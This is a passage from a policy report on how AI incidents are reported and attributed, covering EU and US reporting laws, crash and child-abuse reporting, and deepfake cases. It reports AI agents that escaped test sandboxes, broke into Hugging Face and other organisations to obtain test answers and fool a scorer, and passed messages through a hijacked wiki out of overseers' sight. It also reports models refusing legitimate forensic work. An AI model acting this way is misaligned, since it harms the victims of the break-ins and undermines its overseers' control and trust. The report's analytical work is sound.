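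The claim about sanctions is more defensible. Part of it is true by definition, since a court can't fine a party it can't locate. The empirical part is that governments respond by making a reachable company answer for harm that someone else began, as in the TAKE IT DOWN Act and the case against Meta. This can leave the maker of a tool with fewer obligations than the platform where the tool's output ends up.

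Whether the platforms are treated too harshly as a result is a separate question. Meta chooses which advertisements to show and earns money from them, so it may deserve part of the blame for fraud it did not commit. A platform that removes a fake nude within 48 hours owes no penalty under the Act. The FTC's complaint site could help settle the question, because victims can use it without knowing who made or posted an image. If the FTC published the number of complaints about each service, including the nudify sites, researchers could compare those numbers with the penalties it eventually imposes.

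## Do mandatory reporting schemes capture harms nobody is tied to?

Mandatory reporting schemes mostly miss harms that nobody is tied to. European and American AI laws place the duty to report on the company that made the system, which must report only after it learns of the harm and connects it to its own product. If the product is unknown, usually no one has to report the harm. The United States treats child sexual abuse material differently, requiring any online company that comes across it to report it, whoever made it. That scheme captures far more cases with an unknown culprit, but most of its AI-related reports in 2025 contained nothing the police could act on.

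The table compares six reporting duties. In EU law, a *provider* is whoever develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under their own name. This is close to what incident databases call the developer. A *frontier developer* is a company that trains the largest models, which California defines as those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

| Scheme | Who must report | Trigger | What the reporter must know first | If nobody can identify the provider |
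|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | A serious incident | That its system caused the incident, or probably did | An organisation using the system must report; otherwise nobody |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models | A serious incident | That its model was involved | Nobody has to report |
| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers | A "critical safety incident" | That its model was involved | Nobody has to report, but the public may |
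| New York, RAISE Act | Frontier developers | The same as in California | That its model was involved | Nobody has to report |
| US crash-reporting order | Carmakers and operators that the order names | A crash above a set severity, with automation in use | That the crash happened | Rarely arises, because the car identifies its maker |
| US CyberTipline | Online companies | Suspected child sexual abuse material, enticement or trafficking | That it is on the company's service | The company must still report |

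### High-risk systems in the EU

Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the authorities of the country where they happened. An incident is serious if it directly or indirectly leads to a death, serious harm to someone's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

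A provider must report an incident as soon as it establishes a causal link between its system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than 15 days after the provider or deployer becomes aware of the incident. If somebody has died, the limit is 10 days and a suspicion is enough. The limit is two days for disrupted infrastructure or a widespread infringement of EU law. The provider may send an incomplete report first and complete it later.

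These deadlines depend on somebody knowing whose system was involved. Suppose the Act had applied to the fake trading site that deceived the Georgia couple in Incident 1681. The company whose tool generated the site would probably never have been told about the fraud, because neither the couple nor the police knew which company to tell. Even if its staff had read about the fraud in a newspaper, they would have had no particular reason to think their tool had been used. The 15 days might have started when the scammers, as deployers, became aware of the harm, but they would have been very unlikely to report it.

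Under Article 26 of the Act, an organisation that uses a high-risk system must tell the provider about a serious incident, and if it cannot reach the provider, it takes on the reporting duty itself. This fallback would help if a hospital's supplier had gone out of business, but not when the user is a criminal, who will not comply, or a private individual, who is not a deployer under the Act.

Most unattributed incidents would fall outside Article 73, which applies to high-risk systems, even if everyone knew the provider. The high-risk category covers stand-alone systems in fields such as biometrics, employment, education, migration and essential services, as well as AI inside products that already have EU safety rules, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Most unattributed incidents involve deepfakes, and deepfake programs do not normally belong to either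 group.

Article 73 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. In July, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act and postponed the rules for high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those inside regulated products. Article 73 concerns only high-risk systems, so companies are unlikely to have to report anything under it before December 2027. According to the law firm Abreu Advogados, some will then report directly to the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator.

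The Act also required the Commission to issue guidance on Article 73 by August 2025. The Commission published a draft with a reporting template and took comments until 7 November that year. When it proposed the amendments, it still listed the guidance as in preparation, and it does not seem to have published a final version since. Guidance could clarify for providers how much evidence makes a causal link reasonably likely, but it could not require a bank, school or social network that sees the harm first to report it.

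### General-purpose models in the EU

Providers of the most capable general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, already have a separate duty under Article 55 to "keep track of, document and report, without undue delay" serious incidents to the AI Office, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, sets reporting deadlines of five days for cybersecurity breaches and 15 days for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine these providers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*.

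The duty applies whatever people use the model for, so it could cover a scam or a deepfake that did enough damage. But the provider can report an incident only if it knows its model was involved. The maker of an open-weight model has no usage logs to check, so it could comply fully while reporting almost nothing.

Companies that keep logs can miss incidents too. In 2026, OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German-language wiki for two months and wrote about 18,000 posts, using the site to pass messages to one another. Outside researchers found the posts, which no official monitoring had caught. OpenAI confirmed the incident on 5 September, weeks after its leadership had learned of it, and filed a report with the Commission. The Commission would not say when the report arrived. The Next Web points out that relying on the provider to notice incidents first is an obvious weakness in a reporting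 scheme when the provider misses one.

It is also unclear how serious an incident must be before a company has to report it. OpenAI reported the wiki posts, although nobody has demonstrated measurable harm from them. It filed no formal report on another security incident, known as RubyGems, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. Nor is it clear whether the Act covers models that escape during testing, because it exempts research and testing before release, except testing in real-world conditions. MLex (2026) reports that lawmakers are debating whether to change this. In November, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had happened and where the EU was affected, as Uuk (2026) notes in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, so it had no reliable count even for two of the world's best-known AI companies.

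### California and New York

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Both laws require frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents", which they define identically, according to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026). Three of the four kinds of incident require actual harm, with thresholds that range from bodily injury to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The fourth covers a model that uses deceptive techniques against its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this and in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. California requires developers to report within 15 days of discovering an incident. New York's deadline is 72 hours, according to Foxxe Labs'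 *New York's AI Safety Reporting Law Sets Benchmark*.

A hacking case from July 2026 shows how narrow the definition is. Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later, OpenAI revealed that its own agents were responsible. They had escaped from a closed test environment and hacked Hugging Face to get the answers to the test. Arnold and Llerena doubt that the state laws required OpenAI to report any of this. Nobody was injured, the financial damage was limited, and it is debatable whether the agents deceived OpenAI or simply used every means available to solve the task. Hugging Face had no duty to report either, because it had not developed the agents.

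OpenAI told the EU's AI Office about the breach. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the breach was reportable under EU law but that future incidents may not be.

SB 53 also provides a hotline for the public, as Wei and Heim (2026) mention in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*. Victims can use it without waiting for a developer to notice the harm, so it is the part of the law best suited to harms with no named party. But the hotline is for critical safety incidents, and few victims of deepfakes or scams have suffered one. A girl whose classmate makes a fake nude of her has no bodily injury to report, and neither does a couple who have lost their savings to a scam. The incident must also involve a frontier model, and someone who has only heard a cloned voice on the phone cannot know whether it did.

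### Carmakers that hear about their crashes

Car crashes are useful for studying accountability bias because the maker is usually easy to identify, so any remaining skew must have other causes. The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, has required named manufacturers and operators to report certain crashes since 2021. Its order covers driver assistance, where the car steers and controls its speed but the driver must stay attentive, and automated driving systems, which are meant to do all the driving.

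NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* applies if an automated driving or driver assistance system was in use at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash. For driver assistance, the crash must also have killed someone, set off an airbag, sent someone to hospital or involved a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. The threshold for automated driving is lower and includes some property damage. Companies have five days to report the most severe crashes and report the others monthly.

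The five days begin when the company receives notice of the crash. Some cars send detailed data to the manufacturer almost immediately, but others send so little that the manufacturer may not learn of a crash unless the owner gets in touch. NHTSA warns that a company with advanced data links may report more crashes than its rivals simply because it learns of more, and that the figures "should not be assumed to be statistically representative of all crashes". The agency does not collect data on how many cars each company has on the road or how far they travel.

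Two fatal crashes involving Ford's BlueCruise system illustrate the problem. Ford collected data from its cars to evaluate the system, but had not designed the programme to transmit crash data. According to Consumer Reports (2026), Ford learned of a death in San Antonio from a social media post two weeks later, and of a crash in Philadelphia from federal investigators a month later.

Tesla, whose cars do transmit crash data, dominates the driver-assistance figures. In the first official count, in 2022, its systems were involved in 273 of 367 such crashes, or 74%, according to the television station WHDH. By August 2025, Tesla had reported more than 2,300 crashes and accounted for 40 of the 43 fatal ones, according to The Verge Today. Automated driving systems had 130 crashes in the 2022 count, including 62 for Waymo, 34 for the shuttle operator Transdev and 23 for Cruise. The total for automated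 systems reached 1,493 by June 2025, according to Espeland (2026), an NHTSA analyst who stressed that the numbers do not support claims about safety.

Tesla's better crash data could account for much of its lead in reported crashes, but probably not its lead in fatal ones, unless other carmakers miss the great majority of deaths. For a rough calculation, suppose that Tesla learned of all its reportable crashes in the 2022 count, while the other carmakers learned of only a third of theirs. The others' 94 reported crashes would then represent 282 actual crashes, and Tesla's share would fall from 74% to 49%. The same correction would raise the others' fatal crashes from three to nine, leaving Tesla with 40 out of 49, or 82%. Tesla's drivers may also use the system over many more miles, but nobody can check this without the missing mileage figures.

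Tesla's own data also have gaps. A severe crash can destroy the equipment that sends the data. In a letter published by Senator Markey's office (2026), two senators say this has reportedly happened in several fatal crashes. In August 2025, NHTSA (2025) opened an inquiry because many of Tesla's reports had arrived months after the crashes. Tesla blamed a fault in its data collection that it said it had fixed. The senators also complain that Tesla, unlike other companies, routinely asks for crash details to be kept confidential, so the public can see that a Tesla was involved but not what happened.

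Two reforms would address different parts of the skew. Consumer Reports wants to require any manufacturer that can receive data from its cars, or monitor how they perform, to identify and report crashes. The senators want companies to disclose how many vehicles they have and how far those vehicles travel. Mileage would make it possible to calculate a crash rate, but the rate would still be too low for a carmaker that does not learn about all its crashes. NHTSA has described the order as an early-warning system for defects, not a way to compare companies, and a biased sample may be good enough for detecting defects.

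### A duty on whoever finds the material

Federal law requires American online companies to report suspected child sexual abuse material, online enticement or child sex trafficking to the CyberTipline when they become aware of it on their services, even if they don't know who is responsible. The duty falls on the company that finds the material instead of the one that made it. Victims and other members of the public can report too. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), an American non-profit, runs the CyberTipline and passes reports to the police.

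NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* counts 21.3 million reports for the year. In about 3 million of them (14%), NCMEC could not tell which country the material came from, let alone who had uploaded it. The report also offers some evidence that a wider reporting duty uncovers hidden harms. Congress extended the duty to enticement and trafficking in 2024, and reports of child sex trafficking rose by 323% the following year. NCMEC thinks the new figure more realistically reflects how common the crime is online.

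Reports linked to generative AI rose from 4,700 in 2023 to 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025, according to NCMEC. Amazon's AI division submitted more than 1.1 million of the 2025 reports after finding suspected abuse material in scans of AI training data. Without Amazon's reports, the 2025 total would be about 400,000, still six times the 2024 figure.

Amazon's reports did not say where the material came from. Fallon McNulty, who runs the CyberTipline, called them "inactionable" for that reason, according to Engadget's *Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data*. Amazon replied that some of the data came from the public web and that its scanning could not provide as much detail as tools for consumers. This is partly plausible, since a file copied from a website arrives without a user account attached. But NCMEC saw significant improvements in Amazon's reports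 in early 2026 and could refer more of them to the police or alert the companies hosting the files, so at least some of the missing information was evidently obtainable.

The reporting form had a single checkbox for generative AI, so a report of an old photograph in training data looked the same as a report of a newly generated image, according to Stanford CIS, a research centre at Stanford Law School. All 380,000 of Amazon's reports in the first half of 2025 matched known abuse material, according to Techdirt's *Six Months Of ‘AI CSAM Crisis’ Headlines Were Based On Misleading Data*. None involved AI-generated images, but for months people took them as evidence of a surge in such images. NCMEC later broke down the reports in more detail. Excluding Amazon's, more than 182,000 reports in 2025 involved offenders who possessed, made or tried to make AI-generated abuse material.

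Requiring companies to report what they find also creates a bias, because ranking them by number of reports mostly measures how large they are and whether they search. Amazon comes first among companies reporting AI-related material because it searched its training data and reported what it found. In 2024, it and its subsidiaries had submitted only 64,195 reports of any kind, according to The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026). Across the whole CyberTipline, five companies accounted for more than 75% of reports in 2025, and just over 300 of the more than 2,000 registered companies reported anything.

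The approach would be hard to apply to some other harms. A company can often recognise an abuse image by comparing its digital fingerprint with a list of known ones, and the image is illegal whether or not AI was involved. A cloned voice on a telephone call leaves no comparable file on a company's server. But social networks and banks do learn about some AI scams, and a law could require them to report those without naming a culprit. The main American record of such scams comes from victims' complaints to the FBI.

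### Letting more people report

Wei and Heim studied reporting in nine industries and argue that schemes should collect reports from more kinds of people when knowledge of incidents is scattered. Their main example is pesticides, where reports come from sources including farm workers, poison control centres, doctors and laboratories. The longer 2025 version of their paper also cites a study estimating that 91% of wildlife collisions with commercial aircraft reached the US aviation regulator's reporting systems. Most reports came through one central system, but at least ten others contributed. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports and added information to another 7%.

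Bird-strike reporting is a good precedent for recording harm without a responsible party, since nobody is responsible for the bird. But it is an easy case, because pilots usually know when they have hit a bird and aren't embarrassed to report it. Victims of an AI scam may not know that AI was involved, and may be ashamed of having fallen for it.

Dixon and Frase (2024), in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, propose combining three reporting channels. Companies would have to report certain incidents, organisations and individuals could voluntarily report others under official guidelines, and the public, journalists and watchdogs could report anything they saw. Dixon and Frase warn against relying on voluntary reports alone, which in American healthcare left incidents out and produced data that nobody could compare.

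Most unattributed harms would enter such a hybrid through the public channel, so its value depends on people using it. The AIID already accepts reports from anyone, but few people send any. Even the well-established CyberTipline received only about 170,000 reports from the public in 2025, under 1% of the total, though reports directly from victims more than doubled to over 5,700. A scheme for AI harms would probably do better if it took copies of the complaints victims already make to the police, banks and schools.

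A common format could help combine the different kinds of records that separate reporting channels produce. The OECD's common reporting framework, published in 2025, sets out 29 criteria for describing an AI incident and leaves each country free to adapt them. According to McGregor (2026), in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, the AIID helped lay the framework's foundations and started work on incident standards at two international standards bodies. The European Commission has said it wants its own reporting rules to align with the framework. If police complaints and company reports used the same fields, researchers could more easily tell when two records describe the same event. But the framework does not require anyone to report, and a shared format would not identify the responsible party if none of the reporters knew who it was.

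An investigating body could do more, because it can start from the harm. Dixon and Frase recommend an independent agency to look for the root causes of significant AI incidents, as the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) does for transport accidents. Ford learned of the crash in Philadelphia from the NTSB. An AI equivalent could also trace a random sample of unattributed incidents.

The comparison with transport has limits. The NTSB has no regulatory authority, and Wei and Heim say companies cooperate partly to get access to information about the accident. An anonymous scammer has no such incentive. The new agency would need legal power to demand records from the platforms, payment firms and AI companies that might have dealt with the scammer, and often nobody would have kept any.

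### Cost, false reports and confidentiality

Companies can object that reporting takes time and money, especially during an emergency. Arnold and Llerena reply that a developer could send a simple notice first and the details after dealing with the incident, and that periodic reports would be enough for most less urgent cases. They think the current state reporting duties, which require little more than a date and a brief summary, are light enough that lawmakers could widen them without adding much burden.

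This answers the objection for a few large developers, but it does not address the workload of whoever receives reports from the public. NCMEC limits its workload by automatically recognising files it has seen before, and only 48% of the images companies sent it in 2025 were unique. Reports of AI scams would mostly be written accounts, which are harder to sort by machine, though language models could help.

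More reports also mean more mistaken ones. Not every report to NCMEC's CyberTipline turns out to involve abuse material, and NHTSA requires carmakers to report a crash even if they have not verified the information or disagree with it. Both organisations accept some errors to hear about more cases. NCMEC then separates reports with enough detail for the police from those without, and carmakers must update their reports when they learn more.

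AI adds the risk that victims will guess which product was involved and name a famous one. A better form would accept "don't know" and ask anyone who names a product how they identified it. Poorly designed details can mislead people, as one ambiguous checkbox did for months with Amazon's reports.

Confidentiality is the hardest objection to answer. A company that writes down how its product hurt someone may have to give that document to the victim's lawyers, which McGregor believes is the main reason companies do not share incidents. He advises governments to begin with security incidents, where officials and companies are used to sharing information. He also welcomes H.R. 9333, a bill introduced in Congress in June 2026 that would define types of AI incident and start with voluntary reporting. Beginning with security may be politically realistic, but a scheme limited to it would probably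 leave out fake nudes, one of the harms most often recorded without a named responsible party.

In aviation, pilots and other staff can report safety problems to NASA, which does not regulate airlines. NASA can guarantee anonymity and offers some protection from liability. Wei and Heim call this the gold standard for voluntary reporting. They add that people who fear a fine will not volunteer information, so one scheme can rarely serve both learning and accountability, and governments may need a separate scheme for each.

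Arnold and Llerena suggest letting companies anonymise and combine their reports so that companies looking for problems are not punished for finding them. They note that under voluntary reporting, companies that share information face more scrutiny than those that do not. Anonymous reports would reduce that penalty and improve the count of harms, but they would also add records without names to public databases. A regulator could avoid some of this by keeping the names itself and publishing, for each type of harm, how many reports identified a developer, a deployer or neither.

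## How does an unknown party come to be named?

People usually learn who an unknown party is when someone searches private records and reveals what they contain. After an AI agent broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI found in its own records that its agents were responsible. After the fake Biden robocall of January 2024, phone companies' records led investigators towards the man behind it. Some victims of AI break-ins in 2026 did not know about the attack until the AI's developer told them.

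### Five days without a name

The agent was inside Hugging Face's systems from 11 to 13 July. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, Hugging Face blamed "an autonomous AI agent system". Its staff had used AI to analyse a log of more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions and worked out the order of events and which credentials (passwords and access keys) the attacker had touched. The attacker's software appeared to be built on a tool for security research.

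Hugging Face's investigators could not tell which language model was behind the attack. It might have been a commercial model that somebody had tricked into ignoring its safeguards, or an open-weight model without any. The safeguards on commercial models also hindered the investigation, because they could not distinguish someone studying an attack from someone planning one. Hugging Face first tried Anthropic's Opus and Fable models, which refused much of the work, according to *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026). The company then used an open-weight model on its own computers.

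An editor recording the incident that day would have had no developer or deployer to enter. Four days later, Axios's *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) still attributed the incident only to an unnamed "AI agent framework".

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe, according to the technical report OpenAI published in August. On 19 July, a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity in OpenAI's research systems. Staff linked it to an internal test of how well OpenAI's models could hack, but at first saw no connection with Hugging Face.

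The connection emerged on 20 July, when OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an account on another company's service. When they contacted Hugging Face, it said it had already replaced two of those credentials in its response to the attack. It had also found the same account, along with the network name of an OpenAI server, in its own investigation. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) announced that its models were responsible.

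The public had little evidence to check at that point. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* pointed out that the two companies had described quite different routes into Hugging Face. The matching credentials and account are much better evidence, because each company had found them separately. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, later examined about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work and found that some 700 agents had joined the attack. With all this evidence, the attribution has more support than all but a few names in an incident database.

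OpenAI's announcement was less clear about when the company knew. It credited OpenAI's security team with discovering the activity internally, which could suggest that the company had caught the attack unaided. Days later, Reuters' *OpenAI failed to detect rogue AI agent for days, sources say* (2026) cited two people who said OpenAI realised its agent was responsible only after Hugging Face's post. OpenAI alleged "several inaccuracies" but did not identify them. Its technical report later confirmed the main point by dating the first evidence of a link to 20 July. Reuters' sources also dated the first contact between the companies to around 20 July, which is three days too late unless they meant the first contact about the agent.

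### What would have stayed unknown

Hugging Face might have traced the attack to OpenAI without help, because it had the name of an OpenAI server. It had also reported the attack to law enforcement, who could have demanded OpenAI's records. But a criminal who had broken into OpenAI could have attacked from the same server, so the name alone would not have shown whose agents carried out the attack. OpenAI does not say when Hugging Face found the server name, so it is hard to judge how close Hugging Face was to identifying the attacker.

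Other facts would probably have stayed hidden. OpenAI used two models, and the one that did most of the damage was a research prototype that only a few of its staff could use, so no outsider could have recognised it by comparing its behaviour with earlier examples. Hugging Face also couldn't have used its own log to rule out a human attacker. It could see what the agents did but not why, whereas METR and Redwood read the agents' written reasoning and concluded that they attacked mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it.

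Outsiders later recovered some evidence. In September, researchers at Parse published a reconstruction of the agents' activity, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1604* (2026). The agents had left a large trail, including nearly a million shortened web links. But by then the researchers knew whose agents to look for.

It is less certain that OpenAI would have found out without Hugging Face. Agents set off the alert on 19 July by interfering with OpenAI's own systems, which played no part in the attack on Hugging Face. If the agents had left those systems alone, the alert might never have sounded. On 27 June, staff had also traced suspicious activity to the same test, but the on-call team advised that there was no need to stop it. OpenAI had records that could identify the attacker, but its staff had to search them and recognise what they meant.

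### Victims who had noticed nothing

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. Staff began on 23 July, reviewed 141,006 test runs, and by the next day had found three incidents in which a Claude model had broken into a real organisation's systems, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The earliest dated from April. Anthropic contacted the three organisations on 27 July and published its findings three days later, while it was still trying to reach one of them. The other two had not noticed the break-ins.

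In one of the incidents, Claude uploaded a malicious program to PyPI, a public library of software. PyPI's security systems could detect the harm without identifying who was responsible, and they removed the program after about an hour. By then it had run on 15 real systems, including the affected company's. Claude had opened its PyPI account with an address from a free email provider, so an investigator who obtained PyPI's records would have found a throwaway account with no obvious link to Anthropic.

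Meta's case became public the following week. According to Fortune (2026), the news site The Information reported it first and Meta then confirmed it. The Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026), however, dates Meta's disclosure to 5 August, the day before Fortune's article, so it is unclear whether Meta volunteered the information or confirmed a leak. The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) reports that Meta's model altered the internal environment of the company it broke into. The public does not know which company that was.

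Anthropic's and Meta's tests both involved Irregular, a firm that evaluates how well AI models can hack. A configuration error had left the models with internet access. OpenAI acknowledged a similar case involving Irregular, separate from the attack on Hugging Face. Martin (2026, *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*) asked whether other clients had experienced the problem, and a spokesperson said the investigation was continuing and declined to give details.

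That refusal does not show that there were more incidents, but if another client's model had attacked someone, the victim might have noticed as little as the two organisations Anthropic reached did. In that case, nobody outside Irregular and its client would have had a reason to look.

Another long delay came between a breach of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and its disclosure to the government. On 19 June, an OpenAI agent that someone had asked to research medical spending broke into a Medicare statistics portal and retrieved non-public data. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after a review of billions of past training and test runs, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). OpenAI told Services Australia, which runs the scheme, on 10 September.

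OpenAI reported the breach by emailing an inbox where members of the public report security flaws. The email described a "security vulnerability" but also explained that an OpenAI model had used the flaw to read files. Staff first saw the email almost 36 hours after it was sent and did not confirm the flaw until 15 September, which suggests that they had not noticed the break-in in June. The prime minister's office heard nine days after the email arrived. Hollingworth (2026) reports in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"* that Anthony Albanese then described the breach at the United Nations.

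| Victim | Did it know before the developer spoke? | Time until the developer told it |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Yes, but not who was responsible | 7 days after the attack ended |
| Anthropic's three organisations | Two did not; the third is unclear | Up to three or four months |
| Meta's unnamed company | Unclear | Unclear |
| Services Australia | Apparently not | 83 days |

Hugging Face is the only one of these victims known to have detected the attack on its own. Without the developers' disclosures, the attacks on the others would probably not have been recorded at all. The disclosures therefore added incidents to the totals of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. If a criminal had attacked Hugging Face with an open-weight model, the developer field in the incident record might still be blank.

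### The fake Biden robocall

Investigators can also name a party that does not intend to come forward. On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters received a call in which a voice like Joe Biden's urged them to save their vote for November. The caller ID showed the phone number of a former chair of the state's Democratic Party, who had nothing to do with the calls.

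Investigators can trace a call with a false caller ID because each phone company that handles it has a record of the company it received the call from. They can start with the recipient's phone company and follow these records back to the company where the call entered the network. American phone companies have to cooperate with these traces. An industry tracing group traced the Biden calls to Lingo Telecom, a phone company in Texas, and then to its customer, Life Corporation. New Hampshire's attorney general named both on 6 February, 16 days after the calls.

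Meanwhile, Pindrop, a company that detects fake voices, tried to identify the tool. It compared the recording with the output of more than 120 speech generators and concluded that it almost certainly came from ElevenLabs. ElevenLabs then reportedly suspended the account responsible. If so, ElevenLabs could connect the recording to a particular customer, but it did not name the customer publicly.

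In late February, Paul Carpenter, a magician in New Orleans, told NBC News that he had made the recording and that a political consultant named Steve Kramer had paid him $150 to do it. Kramer soon admitted commissioning the calls and said he had wanted to draw attention to the dangers of AI. Investigators might well have reached Kramer anyway through the records of the companies that distributed the calls, but Carpenter's account made his role public sooner.

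The Federal Communications Commission, which regulates American phone companies, fined Kramer $6 million, and Lingo agreed to pay $1 million. Kramer said he would not pay. In June 2025, a New Hampshire jury acquitted him of voter suppression and of impersonating a candidate, although he had never denied being behind the calls. Identifying him settled who had done it, but the jury still had to decide whether his actions amounted to those crimes.

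These penalties were imposed on the consultant and a phone company, not on ElevenLabs, the AI company that Pindrop's analysis had identified. Identifying the AI developer therefore does not always shift the blame to it.

### The fake Marcos recording

Three months after the Biden calls, a recording spread of a voice like that of the Philippine president, Ferdinand Marcos Jr., ordering an attack on China. It became Incident 676 in the AI Incident Database. The president's communications office called it a fake and blamed foreign actors. That description may rule out a Filipino prankster, but it does not identify a country, organisation or person. The database lists the deployers as "Unknown actors" and "Unknown actors targeting Ferdinand Marcos Jr.", and its entry for the developer is a general label for makers of synthetic audio technology.

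The database's summary of the incident contains none of the three kinds of evidence that helped solve the Biden case: a trail from the listener back to the source, a match with a particular voice generator, and a confession.

The way the recording spread may partly explain this. The database lists YouTube and social media among the systems involved. Anyone can download an online clip and repost it, so the account a viewer finds may belong to someone who had no part in making it. YouTube could have records of who uploaded each copy, but Philippine investigators would have needed the cooperation of an American company to get them, and perhaps of another government if the uploader lived abroad. Even then, an uploader who had used false details might have remained unknown.

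Without a match to a known voice generator, investigators could not tell which developer might have the maker's account details, so they had no second company to ask. A confession was also less likely than in New Hampshire, where Carpenter, a freelancer, could present himself as having done a small job for someone else. Somebody working for a foreign government would have far more to lose by talking to a reporter.

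### Whom each route can reach

These cases involve several routes to a name. None of them is sure to reach both the developer and the deployer.

| Route | Whom it can reach | Where it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure by the developer | The developer itself, or customers using its service | Open-weight models, and companies that do not search or do not speak |
| Intermediaries' records | Whoever held the phone line, account or payment card | False identities, missing records and companies abroad |
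| Forensic analysis of the output | The tool, and through it the developer | Unfamiliar tools; it does not identify the user |
| Confession | The person who did it, whoever hired them and often the tool | Anyone with much to lose |
| Police work | People and companies whose records or devices the police can obtain | Suspects abroad and cases too small to justify the effort |

Police work overlaps with the other routes because much of it is forcing people to open their records. In Thibodaux, Louisiana, investigators traced fake nudes of schoolgirls to two boys without waiting for an AI company to come forward.

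Forensic analysis points to the developer, while intermediaries' records usually point to the deployer. An investigator who has identified only one of them needs evidence linking it to the other. In the Biden case, ElevenLabs' customer records could have provided that link, though only if the forensic analysis had identified the right tool, which is far from guaranteed. With an open-weight voice generator, that link would not have been available, but investigators could still have traced the calls to Life Corporation, and Carpenter could still have confessed.

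The ways of identifying an unknown party affect accountability bias differently. Disclosure is more likely to reveal harms caused by companies that log what their models do. Phone tracing works equally well whether the caller used a famous commercial product or an obscure free one, so using it more widely would identify more deployers without favouring any type of tool. It would not help trace whoever was behind a YouTube video. Hugging Face might have named OpenAI on the first day if the agents that attacked it had carried a reliable identifier for their owner, but they evidently had none that its staff could use.

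### Do databases catch up?

The AIID revises records as more becomes known. Incident 1604, its record of the attack on Hugging Face, lists OpenAI as both developer and deployer. The first source attached to it is Hugging Face's statement from 16 July, when the company did not know whose model was involved. An earlier copy in Japanese, the AI Incident Database's *インシデント 1604* (2026), already named OpenAI but had different editor's notes. The later notes cover events up to 25 September, including Parse's reconstruction, so editors kept working on the record after it named OpenAI.

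The later version still lists an "Unidentified pre-release OpenAI model" among the systems involved, although OpenAI had said on 28 July that the model was an internal prototype it never intended to release.

The Biden robocall was likewise still on the database's *Unknown* page in July 2026, more than two years after the names in its description became public. Incident 676 is dated 24 April 2024, but according to its description the recording spread in July, and the summary has no note explaining the difference.

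Late revisions also affect trends. Suppose 20% of incidents have no named party when an editor first enters them, and half of those parties are identified within two years. A researcher who downloaded the database would find no named party in 20% of the newest incidents but only 10% of those more than two years old. The share of anonymous incidents would appear to have doubled only because there had been more time to identify the parties in older cases. This could explain some of the apparent growth in incidents with an unknown developer since 2023, although the spread of deepfakes and scams is probably a bigger cause.

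Researchers could measure the effect, because each AIID record links to its earlier versions. They could take the incidents that began without a named party and check how many had one after six months, a year and two years. They would have to read the descriptions as well as the labels, or they would miss cases like the robocall. It would help if editors also recorded when a party was first named and who named it. The five days in which Hugging Face's attacker was unknown would then stay visible in the data, and researchers could see how often the name came from the developer itself.

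## Can forensic analysis identify the AI tool?

Forensic analysis can usually identify the tool that made a fresh, unaltered file if analysts already have samples of that tool's output. It works less well on files that people have edited or reposted. If the tool is new, analysts often attribute the file to a better-studied tool. A match can justify asking a company to search its records, but it is weak grounds for listing the company as the developer in an incident database.

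*Forensic attribution* means inferring which AI tool made a piece of content from traces in the output, without relying on a deliberate mark. It is harder than detection, which only establishes that AI made the content. A detector might have confirmed that the nude images in Thibodaux were fake, but it would not have made the developer field of Incident 1315 more specific.

*SAGA* (Kundu, Mohanty and colleagues, 2025) shows that a network can detect AI-generated videos without being able to identify which tool made them. A network trained to separate real videos from AI-generated ones was right 99.9% of the time even on nine generators whose videos were not in its training data. But when the researchers plotted how such a network represented videos, all the generators except one fell into a single "fake" cluster. They had to train it further, on videos labelled by generator, before it could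 tell the tools apart.

### How tools leave traces

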